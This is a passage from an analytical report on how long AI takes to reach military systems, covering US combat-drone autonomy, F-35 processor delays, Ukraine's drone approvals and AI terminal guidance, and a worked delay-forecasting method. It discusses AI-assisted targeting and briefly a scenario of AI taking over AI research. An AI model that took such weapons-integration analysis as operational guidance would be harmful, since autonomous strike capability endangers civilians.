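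There is no public evidence that any of the mission software in these flights came from a frontier model. Such a model would be too large and slow for the task. Programmers may still have used one to write some of the code.

The programme may still use language models on the ground. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the drones, wants to ask one after a flight why the autonomy software did what it did. That capability was still in development in early 2026. A debriefing model would not need to fit on the aircraft, so the Air Force could replace it much faster than one on board. However, a model can give a convincing but wrong explanation.

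The separation therefore mainly speeds up updates to small, specialised AI. It would also make a general-purpose model easier to install later, if one became small, fast and predictable enough.

### Two test aircraft

Tests on crewed aircraft have shown how quickly AI software can change when a pilot is aboard to take over. AI agents first flew the X-62A, the US Air Force's modified F-16, in December 2022, and it began dogfighting a crewed F-16 in September 2023. *Up to Speed* (Strauss 2024) gives later dates, probably because the Pentagon did not announce the dogfights until April 2024.

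The 21 test flights took place over about ten months, an average of one every two weeks. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of code, or nearly 5,000 per flight. These averages do not show how long any single update took. Strauss also describes the changed software as flight-critical, so the X-62A is not an example of changing tactics without changing flight software.

In Europe, an AI agent called Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, flew Saab's Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, again with a safety pilot in the cockpit. Centaur manoeuvred the jet in practice combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the last flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur is a specialised combat agent, not a chatbot, although Mobility Engineering's *Are Military Avionics Systems Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) introduces it alongside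 Microsoft's definition of agents built on generative AI.

The Gripen E also separates flight-critical software from tactical software, and Saab advertises that engineers can write code in the morning and fly it in the afternoon. Three flights in a week are consistent with this. But the companies did not say how much they changed the Centaur AI between flights, so the slogan is not evidence that they updated it the same day.

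Neither project delivered a fielded capability, which would require approved software that ordinary squadrons could use without a test team, in bad weather and against an enemy trying to confuse it. Maintenance crews would also need to be able to load an update and undo it if it failed. The CCAs have gone further than the two crewed jets in that they fly with nobody on board to take over. But they still fly with test teams in controlled airspace, and a missile launch at a simulated target provides little evidence of whether the software can identify a real one. In 2024 Strauss reported that the Air Force expected its first AI-enabled drones to be operating by 2028. If Hivemind enters service that year, at least 22 months will have passed since its first CCA flight.

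### The F-35's new processor

Block 4, a large package of new weapons, sensors and other features for the F-35, depends on new hardware for its computing power. That hardware upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), gives the fighter a new central processor, more memory and a new cockpit display.

TR-3 was originally due in April 2023 (NGAUS, *F-35 Fighter Program Faces Further Delays*), but its first test flight took place only that January (Losey 2023, *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades*). In July 2024, after a year-long halt in deliveries, the Pentagon began accepting jets with interim software that was good enough only for training. By mid-September it had accepted 36 and was withholding $5 million for each, about $180 million in total, until they could fly in combat (Losey 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*).

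Lockheed Martin announced in June 2025 that it had finished a combat-capable version of the F-35's TR-3 upgrade. Defense One (2025) reported that GAO expected the upgrade to be fully ready only in 2026. Lockheed replied that it had completed all the work its contract required. In June 2026 the newer jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, and TR-3 was more than three years late. A forecaster who treated Lockheed's announcement as the completion date would have been at least a year too early.

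Quality defects in the processor contributed to the delay, and managers told auditors that its design was mature only in July 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*. Unstable software and a late camera system continued to delay the work after that. Partitioning might have made some of the software easier to test, but it would not have produced a working processor any sooner.

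These problems also delayed Block 4. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that Block 4 would cost over $6 billion more than first estimated and finish at least five years late, even though the programme planned to cut its scope. Some features that need an engine upgrade will be delayed until about 2033, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Government Accountability Office warns Lockheed Martin’s F-35 Block 4 upgrades face delays*.

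Older aircraft need the new processor too. A US Navy maintenance depot finished its first F-35B conversions in June 2026 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). The United States has more than 800 F-35s, so two generations of computer will probably stay in service together for years, and software teams will have to support both. Liu and Noble describe early plans to reserve part of the F-35's existing processor for software that follows the open standards. If that works, some updates that fit in the reserved space may no longer have to wait for a new processor.

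### Which delays the separation removes

| Source of delay | Effect of separating mission software |
|---|---|
| Recertifying flight software | Removes most of it, if the flight software's checks are complete |
| Dependence on one software supplier | Reduces it, while rivals can afford to keep competing |
| Testing tactics and target identification | Leaves it in place |
| Limits of the onboard computer | Leaves them in place until the hardware changes |
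| Building the aircraft | Leaves it in place |

If mission software weren't separated from flight software, a small improvement in tactics could reopen the whole flight approval, and the Air Force would have to negotiate every change with the aircraft's manufacturer. Once the two are separated, operational testing may become the longest step in an update, especially for software that helps choose targets.

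The onboard computer will matter more as the drones age, because any model too large for it will have to wait for a hardware upgrade. The new computer would need qualification, and the flight software might need retesting to show that it still ran correctly. The CCA could run into the F-35's problem later, although a smaller aircraft with no cockpit should be easier to upgrade.

The Air Force plans to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Even at 50 a year, the remaining 850 or so would take 17 years to build. A software update could reach every finished drone within weeks, but at the end of the decade most of the planned fleet would still be unbuilt.

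## Commercial AI on Ukraine's drones

Ukrainian companies have taken AI-guided drones from prototype to combat in under a year, using commercial parts and needing far fewer approvals than the US Air Force requires for its combat drones. But the AI on board is small and specialised. There is no documented case of a frontier model, or even a small general-purpose language model, running on a drone in this war.

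### From workshop to front line

Small private companies usually develop Ukraine's new drones, building a prototype from commercial parts, many of them Chinese, in a few weeks to six months. The time estimate comes from CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, which relies largely on interviews with officials, soldiers and companies.

The company then has to get soldiers to try the drone, either by approaching a military unit or by applying to Brave1, a government programme for defence start-ups. Brave1 pays for test samples and helps with trials and paperwork, according to the Defence Procurement Agency's *How a Drone Manufacturer Supplies Their Product to the Ukrainian Armed Forces* (2025).

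The next step is codification, Ukraine's procedure for approving a product for military supply and giving it a stock code. The company submits its design documents, specifications and test reports, and a defence ministry commission decides. The central procurement agency is not allowed to buy a drone without a code. Soldiers may well be using the drone before then, because charities buy many drones and some brigades build their own, according to KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics.

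Once the drone has a code, the agency can sign a contract with the company. Units can also order the drone themselves through DOT-Chain Defence, a state-run online marketplace, and the agency pays. Items already in stock reach units in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026).

After using the drones in combat, soldiers rate them on the marketplace and ask for improvements, and some companies send engineers to work near the front. Speed matters because each side adapts to the other. When Russian drones began using radio frequencies of 500–600 MHz, Ukrainian jammers for that band reached the front within two to three months. If Russia responds about as fast, a product that took a year to approve would often be obsolete by the time it was approved.

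CSIS estimated how long each stage took before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022:

| Stage | Before the invasion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Tests and approval | 1 to 2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other products |
| Contract | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
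| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

Together, the stages took roughly 7 to 28 years before the invasion and now take about six months to two and a half years. The real improvement is somewhat smaller, because the old figures include missiles and stalled state projects while many of the new ones are for drones, but it is still very large.

Approval is now one of the shortest stages for a drone. If it takes two weeks of a six-month process, abolishing it would save only about 8 per cent of the time.

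### The March 2026 reform

Ukraine nevertheless simplified codification further. *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026), a note by the Ukrainian law firm Sayenko Kharenko, dates the reform to 2 March 2026.

Previously, the defence ministry evaluated a product only if a state customer had confirmed a need for it, so a company with an unfamiliar idea first had to persuade an official that the state needed it. The ministry now evaluates any product, whether or not the state plans to buy it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

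The reform also lets manufacturers approve their own technical specifications and register them without a state customer's consent. This should help with AI updates, because a company that improves its target detector can presumably revise the specification itself. For unmanned systems and short-range jammers, the manufacturer's quality certificate is now enough for a purchase, with no further state inspection.

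The obvious weakness is that companies now vouch for their own products, and a quality certificate from an unreliable seller is little evidence that a product works. KSE Institute found that some jammer sellers had used cheap electronics that did not perform as advertised. In tests, their jammers could not stop even basic drones.

Ukraine relies partly on combat results to identify bad products. The anti-corruption agency NACP (2026) announced that the defence minister had ordered officials in March to base drone requirements on battlefield data. Software now ranks drones by their results, and the General Staff uses the ranking to decide which to buy. A bad drone should therefore lose its orders, but only after soldiers have relied on it. A new drone has no combat record to place it in the ranking.

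Codification can still delay a finished product. In June 2026 the Ukrainian company Chaklun was showing a jet-powered interceptor that uses computer vision to find enemy drones. It could not supply it to Ukraine's special forces until the government certified it, which the company expected to take a few more weeks, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Chaklun awaiting certification for turbojet interceptor UAV*.

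### How many approvals, and how fast

By mid-June 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had codified 1,000 types of weapons and equipment that year (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine has officially approved 1,000 pieces of weaponry for service in 2026*, 2026). The total for the first half of the year was 1,184, up from 765 a year earlier (*Innovative UAS, UGVs, and ammunition*, 2026), though some later reports give it as 1,000. By the end of August the total was 1,526 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare*, 2026), including 565 Ukrainian-made drone systems, or more than two a day.

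These totals also cover radios, vehicles and ammunition, and they do not show how many of the drones carry AI. They also do not show that each approval became faster, because the ministry may have received more applications.

The official time limit for codification is 10 days, down from 20 before 2024. The limit applies only if the company's documents are complete and correct, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. As with American security approvals, much of the work comes before the official period begins. CSIS's figure of two weeks for drones is probably a better guide, but it comes from interviews and is not a measured average.

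According to *The Ministry of Defence expedites the procurement process*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 41 per cent of the drone types codified in 2024 received a first contract from the ministry within three months. For jammers and similar equipment, the figure was 82 per cent.

Money is probably a large part of the reason, since quick approval does little for a company if the state has no money left for its drone. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a report by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French think tank Ifri, found that the government could afford only about a third of what Ukraine's arms industry could produce. The procurement agency has since doubled its drone spending, to about $8 billion in the first half of 2026.

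### The guidance test

In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 tested AI guidance systems to help decide which to buy. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* calls this the first large-scale test of such systems with a single scenario and clear criteria.

Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

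It is possible to work out how good a drone has to be to pass. Suppose it hits with probability p on each attempt, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The chance of three hits is p³. There are three ways to get exactly two hits, each with probability p²(1 − p). The chance of passing is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
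| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 97% |

A drone that hits its target half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. The test distinguishes poor systems from good ones reasonably well, but three attempts are too few to measure how good a system is. A drone that hit only 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so a single pass is strong evidence only that the true hit rate is above 14 per cent.

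The seven results are more informative together. If all seven systems had the same hit rate, six passes would be reasonably likely for any rate between about 50 and 95 per cent. The systems therefore seem to work, at least on average. The one failure is weak evidence that the seventh system is worse than the rest, because even if all seven had a hit rate of 80 per cent, the chance of at least one failing would be slightly more than half.

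The conditions were also easier than combat can be. The ministry's account does not mention jamming, smoke, decoys or other vehicles nearby. The test showed that the drones could hit a vehicle they had locked on to, but not that they could tell an enemy vehicle from a civilian one. The ministry says a person still decides whether to strike.

For a cheap drone, a test like this is enough to justify a purchase. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target 20 per cent of the time with a pilot alone, and a $100 guidance module raises this to 50 per cent (the prices are invented). Each hit then costs $1,200 on average instead of $2,500. When the drone misses, the unit loses $600 and can launch another. If the system turns out worse than expected, the army can stop buying it.

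A failure on a crewed aircraft, unlike one on a drone, can kill the crew, and there is no second attempt. Proving the aircraft's flight software by testing alone would take the 3 billion failure-free hours calculated earlier, whereas three attempts at the Ukrainian test take less than four minutes of flight at 100 kilometres an hour.

The low standard of proof also depends on where soldiers use the drones, because a drone that misses its target in a town may hit a house.

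### What runs on the drones

Most AI guidance on Ukrainian drones comes in a module that engineers add to the drone's ordinary electronics. The module has a camera and a small computer. After the pilot selects a target, it steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the AI may be in control for less than half a minute.

Kostiuk and colleagues found that the simplest modules follow a patch of the image that contrasts with its background, without using machine learning. More advanced ones use a neural network trained to recognise types of object, which helps the drone stay on target among trees or wrecks. One Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, the Saker Scout, can reportedly recognise up to 64 types of military target.

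Both sides use commercial hardware, including NVIDIA's Jetson modules. Ukrainian developers also use cheaper boards. KSE Institute reports that Russian drones with machine vision can find targets by themselves at 300–500 metres, close to the distance in the Ukrainian test.

Commercial hardware saves the years it would take to develop a military computer, but fitting it to a drone still takes work. If a company wrote its guidance software for a different camera and processor than the drone maker uses, engineers have to adapt and test the combination. Kostiuk and colleagues write that companies also tune modules to particular airframes, so soldiers cannot move them from one drone to another in the field. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and an improvement to one may take some time to reach the rest.

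The public record contains no example of a language model, or of a vision-language model that interprets images and text together, running on board a Ukrainian or Russian drone. One could exist in secret, and the smallest such models would fit on a Jetson. But each side takes apart the other's drones, and the software that Ukrainian specialists found on a captured Molniya was an object detector. Small vision models are also faster, so there is little reason to steer with a language model.

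Ukraine uses language models away from the drones, to search intercepted messages and combine reports for commanders. KSE Institute found that the models were unreliable with maps. A model asked to show all tanks within 10 kilometres might give different answers each time. Developers can avoid this by having the model write a database query for ordinary software to run, though someone still has to check that the query is right.

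Russia may use AI to plan its attacks. Yurii Cherevashenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that some long attacks on Odesa, in waves with very short pauses, would have been extremely difficult to plan without it. He added that the scale was hard to judge (Kostenko, 2026, *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*). He inferred this from the pattern of attacks, which does not show what kind of AI Russia used, if any.

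*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If that happens, the AI would most likely run on headquarters servers, where it could be a frontier model, and send orders to drones that carry much simpler software.

Forecasts for Ukraine therefore need separate estimates for vision models and frontier models. A new vision model can reach a drone within months, and perhaps weeks if the module is already in service. No frontier model has yet entered service on board a drone, so the lag for one is unknown.

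### Hit rates and failures

The usual evidence that AI guidance works is the rise in hit rates mentioned earlier. CSIS's acquisition study reports a rise from about 20 per cent to "as high as" 70 per cent, which suggests that 70 per cent is the best result, not the average. Pilots may also save guided drones for targets that suit the guidance, which would make it look better than it is.

The defence ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the beginning of the year. It does not give the starting number, so this could mean a rise from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. The figure is good evidence that AI guidance is spreading, but it does little to show that the guidance is getting better, because the ministry does not say how many drones missed. If units launched ten times as many guided drones, they would get ten times as many hits without any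 improvement in accuracy.

Three other statistics are easy to confuse because they all involve 95 per cent, but none is the share of drones that use AI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones account for over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. That figure includes drones that a person flies all the way to the target. A photo caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* puts the success rate of AI-assisted interceptor drones at up to 95 per cent. Chomsky reports in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that one Ukrainian company has automated 95 per cent of the steps in intercepting a Shahed attack drone.

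The last example is still useful for timing, because the company went from a prototype to successful use in combat in less than a year with Brave1's support. The operator chooses the target and orders the attack, and the interceptor carries out the rest of the attack itself. Interceptors are among the easier weapons to automate because they operate in the air, where there are fewer civilians than on roads.

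Other systems have done worse in combat. KSE Institute reports that early guidance modules often lost track of a vehicle that passed behind an obstacle and treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Newer ones can recognise it. Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets several drones coordinate an attack, but units typically use it with only three to eight drones. Soldiers told Kostiuk and colleagues that they remained cautious about larger swarms, which are expensive and need reliable communications.

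Fully autonomous attacks have had little documented success. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that about two years ago, near Bakhmut, a Ukrainian team launched ten quadcopters with instructions to attack whatever they saw. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. This is one man's account. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation.

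American products have failed in Ukraine too. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drones had trouble with Russian jamming, and the company redesigned them. Tests in the United States had evidently not prepared either drone for the front. This is a reason to doubt results from tests without realistic jamming, perhaps including Ukraine's own.

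Both armies adopt whatever works soonest, and against jamming that is sometimes fibre-optic cable rather than AI. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. They are heavier and slower, but a pilot can fly them right up to the target without AI. KSE Institute estimates that about 15 per cent of Russian drones now use such cables.

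### What other countries can copy

Even in peacetime, other armed forces can buy the same processors and keep the guidance software separate from the flight controller. They can also let units choose their own drones and copy the Ukrainian test, which had a simple scenario and a pass mark that companies knew in advance.

Ukraine's tolerance of risk is harder to copy. The shortened approval allows weapons into service only during the war, and officials told CSIS they expect every system to go through the full procedure afterwards. Ukraine also gets combat results every day, while a peacetime army has to produce its own jamming and find a range where jamming is allowed. US law bans many Chinese components from military drones, so American manufacturers cannot use some of the cheapest parts.

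This speed may extend to somewhat larger weapons. The Palianytsia, a Ukrainian cruise missile, went from concept to prototype in a year and a half. The American average for reaching a first capability is more than twelve years, but a prototype is a much earlier milestone.

The United States has tried twice to buy cheap drones quickly. The Pentagon announced the first attempt, Replicator, in August 2023 and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. It mostly chose existing products, including a version of the Altius, to skip much of the development. But by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to press reports at the time. That was fast for the Pentagon but very slow compared with Ukraine, whose procurement agency delivered 984,009 drones between 2022 and some point in 2025.

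The second attempt is Drone Dominance. In July 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and gave lower-ranking commanders more authority to buy them. A $1 billion programme followed in December to buy more than 300,000 attack drones in four rounds over about two years. The first round was to deliver 30,000 drones by July 2026 at about $5,000 each, and the last round 150,000 at about $2,300 each.

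Drone Dominance resembles the Ukrainian system more closely than Replicator did. The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first trials at Fort Benning in February 2026. Soldiers flew and scored the drones, and the Pentagon planned to order about $150 million worth afterwards. Companies that do well can win larger orders in later rounds. Without a confirmed count of deliveries, the figure of 30,000 drones remains a target, and Replicator's record is a reason for caution about it.

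Ukraine aims to build seven million drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). At that rate it would produce 300,000 in about 16 days. Scale also helps AI improve faster, because more drones in combat means more video of real targets to train on. An army that uses up its stock within weeks can put the latest guidance software in the next batch, while one that stores drones for a possible war will have to update them in the warehouse or fight with old software.

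## Estimating the delay and using it in forecasts

Recorded delays range from two weeks to approve a Ukrainian drone to more than twelve years to deliver a major American weapon. No single figure covers both, so a forecaster has to estimate the delay for each system from the steps that apply to it.

### The procedure

1. Name the place where the AI will sit, and decide what will count as its arrival there.
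2. List the approvals that apply, along with any wait for new hardware or for a model small enough to fit.
3. Mark which of these steps can run at the same time.
4. Give each step a low, a middle and a high duration, from recorded cases where there are any.
5. Combine the steps into a range of totals. The result is the entry lag.
6. Add half the refresh interval to get the average age of the model in use.

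The fifth step is easy to get wrong because the durations are skewed. An approval that normally takes eight weeks cannot finish eight weeks early, but it can easily finish half a year late.

Suppose three steps follow one another, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of taking 4 weeks, a 50 per cent chance of taking 8 and a 25 per cent chance of taking 26. The three medians add up to 24 weeks, but the median total is 38 weeks. The project finishes within 24 weeks only if no step takes 26, and the chance of that is 0.75³, or 42 per cent.

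Parallel steps cause a similar problem. If two unrelated reviews each have an even chance of ending by week 10, the chance that both have ended by then is one in four.

Adding up all the high values overestimates the likely delay, since the chance that all three steps take 26 weeks is one in 64 if the steps are independent. But if a staff shortage slows every office at once, all three may well run late together, and the forecaster should widen the range.

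### A model released in January 2027

Suppose a company that already supplies the Pentagon releases a frontier model on 15 January 2027. All the durations below are assumptions, some of them informed by recorded cases. As before, the low and high values each have a 25 per cent chance and the middle value has a 50 per cent chance.

| Place | Step | Low | Middle | High | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
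| Office network | Preparing the model for the government cloud | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | First |
| Office network | Security checks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | After preparation |
| Decision support on a secret network | Installing the model | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 weeks | First |
| Decision support on a secret network | Security approval | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 40 weeks | After installation |
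| Decision support on a secret network | Adapting and retesting connected software | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 30 weeks | Alongside security approval |
| Mission autonomy on a US combat drone | Waiting for a small model to match the January model | 9 months | 15 months | 30 months | First |
| Mission autonomy on a US combat drone | Fitting the small model to the drone | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months | After the wait |
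| Mission autonomy on a US combat drone | Flight and operational tests | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | After fitting |
| Mission autonomy on a US combat drone | Safety, legal and autonomy reviews | 3 months | 9 months | 24 months | Alongside the tests |

These totals come from working through every combination. The model has at most a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the 80 per cent range and at most a 10 per cent chance of arriving after it.

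| Place | Sum of middle values | Chance of arriving by then | Median | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | 8 weeks | 62% | 8 weeks (March 2027) | 6 to 16 weeks |
| Decision support | 20 weeks | 42% | 32 weeks (August 2027) | 16 to 50 weeks |
| Mission autonomy | 33 months | 32% | 42 months (July 2030) | 27 to 60 months |

Each step has only three possible values, so the totals move in jumps, and a median of 32 weeks means roughly six to eight months. A simulation that drew thousands of random durations would give smoother results, but they would be no more reliable than the assumptions.

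The office estimate matches the eight weeks that Gemini took to reach GenAI.mil, but this is a weak test because the assumed durations came partly from the same case. Under this estimate, the model has only about a 6 per cent chance of meeting the Pentagon's 30-day target. If models were replaced every 12 weeks, the one in use would be 14 weeks old on average. A company new to the platform should expect a delay closer to OpenAI's 29 weeks.

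For decision support, the best comparison is the replacement of Claude on classified networks, which took nearly seven months. The match is inexact because the Pentagon was changing many systems at once and the time is counted from an order rather than a model's release.

The drone estimate has the least evidence behind it. Without the wait for a small model, the same assumptions give a median of 27 months, which fits the 22 months or more that Hivemind will need between its first flight on a combat drone and service. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, gives examples of drones that were much faster and much slower. LUCAS, an attack drone that a very small company copied from the Iranian Shahed, went from contract to combat in less than a year. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy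 helicopter meant to meet an urgent request from 2011, flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to get rid of it five years later. Both cases count from a contract and include building an aircraft, so they don't test the estimate directly, but they suggest that a range of 27 to 60 months is too narrow.

A detector that the January model helps to train needs its own, much shorter delay estimate. In Ukraine, such a detector could be in use on a drone within a few months.

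For flight-critical software it makes more sense to estimate a probability than a duration, because at the pace of the current civil standard, guidance for the most critical software might appear around 2034, long after the company has withdrawn its January 2027 model. Somewhere under 10 per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that any model at least as capable will be flying an aircraft in regular service by the end of 2035. That figure is a judgement, and most of it comes from the possibility that a military authority accepts the risk on an uncrewed aircraft. The estimate for nuclear systems should probably be lower. Satellites are the exception in this group, because an operator can send up a small model within months of its release if a suitable computer is already in orbit.

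### What published forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI progress usually predict when a model will be able to do something. Military units get that capability later, and the best-known forecasts differ greatly in how much delay they allow for.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building a product from it and getting people to use the product each have their own speed limit, and that these limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a suspect will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

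One of their examples, a tool for predicting sepsis, shows why testers struggle with complex models. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A target detector could fail in the same way if, for example, every tank in its training images stood on a test range.

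Narayanan and Kapoor state that they do not consider military AI. The best reply to anyone who applies their argument to it is *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* by Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point. Sullivan argues that the usual limits on the speed of adoption are weak in armed forces because rivals push each other to adopt early, taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of failure, and secrecy hides mistakes that a court or customer would expose. Sullivan cites as evidence the use of Claude in Iran and the Israeli targeting software that raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

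The reply is convincing for decision support, where most of its evidence comes from. It is weaker for flight-critical software, because an air force itself bears the loss of a crewed jet. Armed forces seem to adopt AI faster when its errors would harm other people than when they would harm their own crews, which fits the pattern of approvals fairly well.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The Pentagon buys more AI for cyber operations and data analysis in late 2026, but bureaucracy slows integration. In reality, a frontier model was already helping to plan strikes by March 2026, so the scenario was too cautious on this point.

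*AI 2027* then removes nearly all of the delay. In 2028, in the version where the AI race continues, a superintelligent AI promises the US military new weapons within a few months. The US and China build factories in special zones where "red tape is waived", and by 2029 they have insect-sized drones and new interceptors for nuclear missiles.

Real interceptors have taken much longer to develop. Steckler writes that the Army's THAAD missile defence system went under contract in 1992, began tests in 1995, failed them for years and entered service in 2008. Its maker blamed the failures partly on rushed development. The scenario's defenders can argue that much of the delay went on fixing mistakes, and that a superintelligent designer would make fewer of them. That is possible, but an interceptor still has to hit a target in flight before anyone can rely on it.

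*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), written by a group that includes some of the scenario's authors, estimates that AI has advanced at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. That estimate is based on measures such as how much AI speeds up programming, which are little guide to factories and test ranges. It is therefore a weak basis for stretching the weapons dates by the same proportion, from 2029 to about 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also clarified that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who wants a date for a weapon has to add the entry lag.

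The capability dates are uncertain too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, shows that the team behind the scenario moved its median dates for a superhuman programmer later during 2025, and that two members moved theirs earlier again in the first months of 2026. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments act. If that happened and the drone estimate above held, the first combat drones with the general ability of a January 2027 model would enter service in the same year as superintelligence. But an AI that capable would probably speed up the work on the drones, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2030 should shorten the later steps instead of adding the full lag.

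### From delivery to effective use

Research on military adoption suggests that forecasts should extend past the day of delivery. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that to adopt a new technology, a state needs both the money for it and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and fights, an idea known as adoption-capacity theory. A rich army may therefore buy a weapon quickly but take years to learn to use it well.

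Steckler describes one such case from experience. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army did not end the pairing until 2025. A lack of trust can also delay a finished update. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed installing AI software because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

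A chatbot requires much less reorganisation than a drone fleet, and GenAI.mil spread quickly. But many people who try a chatbot use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, yet it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise argues that the capacity to spread a technology through an economy and an army matters more than inventing it. *Engines of Power*, by Ding and Allan Dafoe, gives the example of Russia. In 1904, Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to benefit fully from electrification.

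AI may spread more easily than electricity did, since much of it arrives over a network and companies want to sell it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz considered the possibility that if private companies drive development, military uses could spread fast and the first country to adopt them might gain little. However, a country that rents its models can lose access to them in a dispute with the supplier, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic showed, and it still has to train its own troops.

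For a complex weapon, it is sensible to add the time from first delivery to competent use. The United States agreed to the transfer of F-16s to Ukraine in May 2023, the first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. The process took this long even though the aircraft was already proven and Ukraine was at war.

### Whether the delay gives warning

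A long delay before a weapon enters service gives a rival useful warning only if the rival learns of the weapon early enough to respond. Suppose a new drone makes its first public flight three years before it enters service, and an opponent needs five years to build a defence. If the opponent starts work at that first flight, its defence will be ready two years after the drone enters service.

The delay gives much more warning of new aircraft and missiles than of software updates that improve the AI in existing ones. Satellite images can show how many combat drones are on a runway, but not which version of the mission software they carry. Once a country has a large fleet of drones that accept new software, its military strength could change within weeks without any visible sign.

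In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) worry that science could move faster than procurement. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the earlier pace, while the US Navy was still deploying missile submarines designed on the assumption that they would be hard to find. This is a thought experiment, and OpenAI sells AI to governments, but the mismatch it describes is real. Procurement delay would also partly protect the submarines, because a rival would have to turn its discoveries into sensors and install them across an ocean. The submarines would be most at risk if better software could find them in data from existing sensors.

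### Whether accepting risk pays

States that tolerate more failures can field cheap weapons sooner, as Ukraine's drone approvals show. A soldier there told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach works when a failure costs a few hundred dollars and a replacement arrives the following week.

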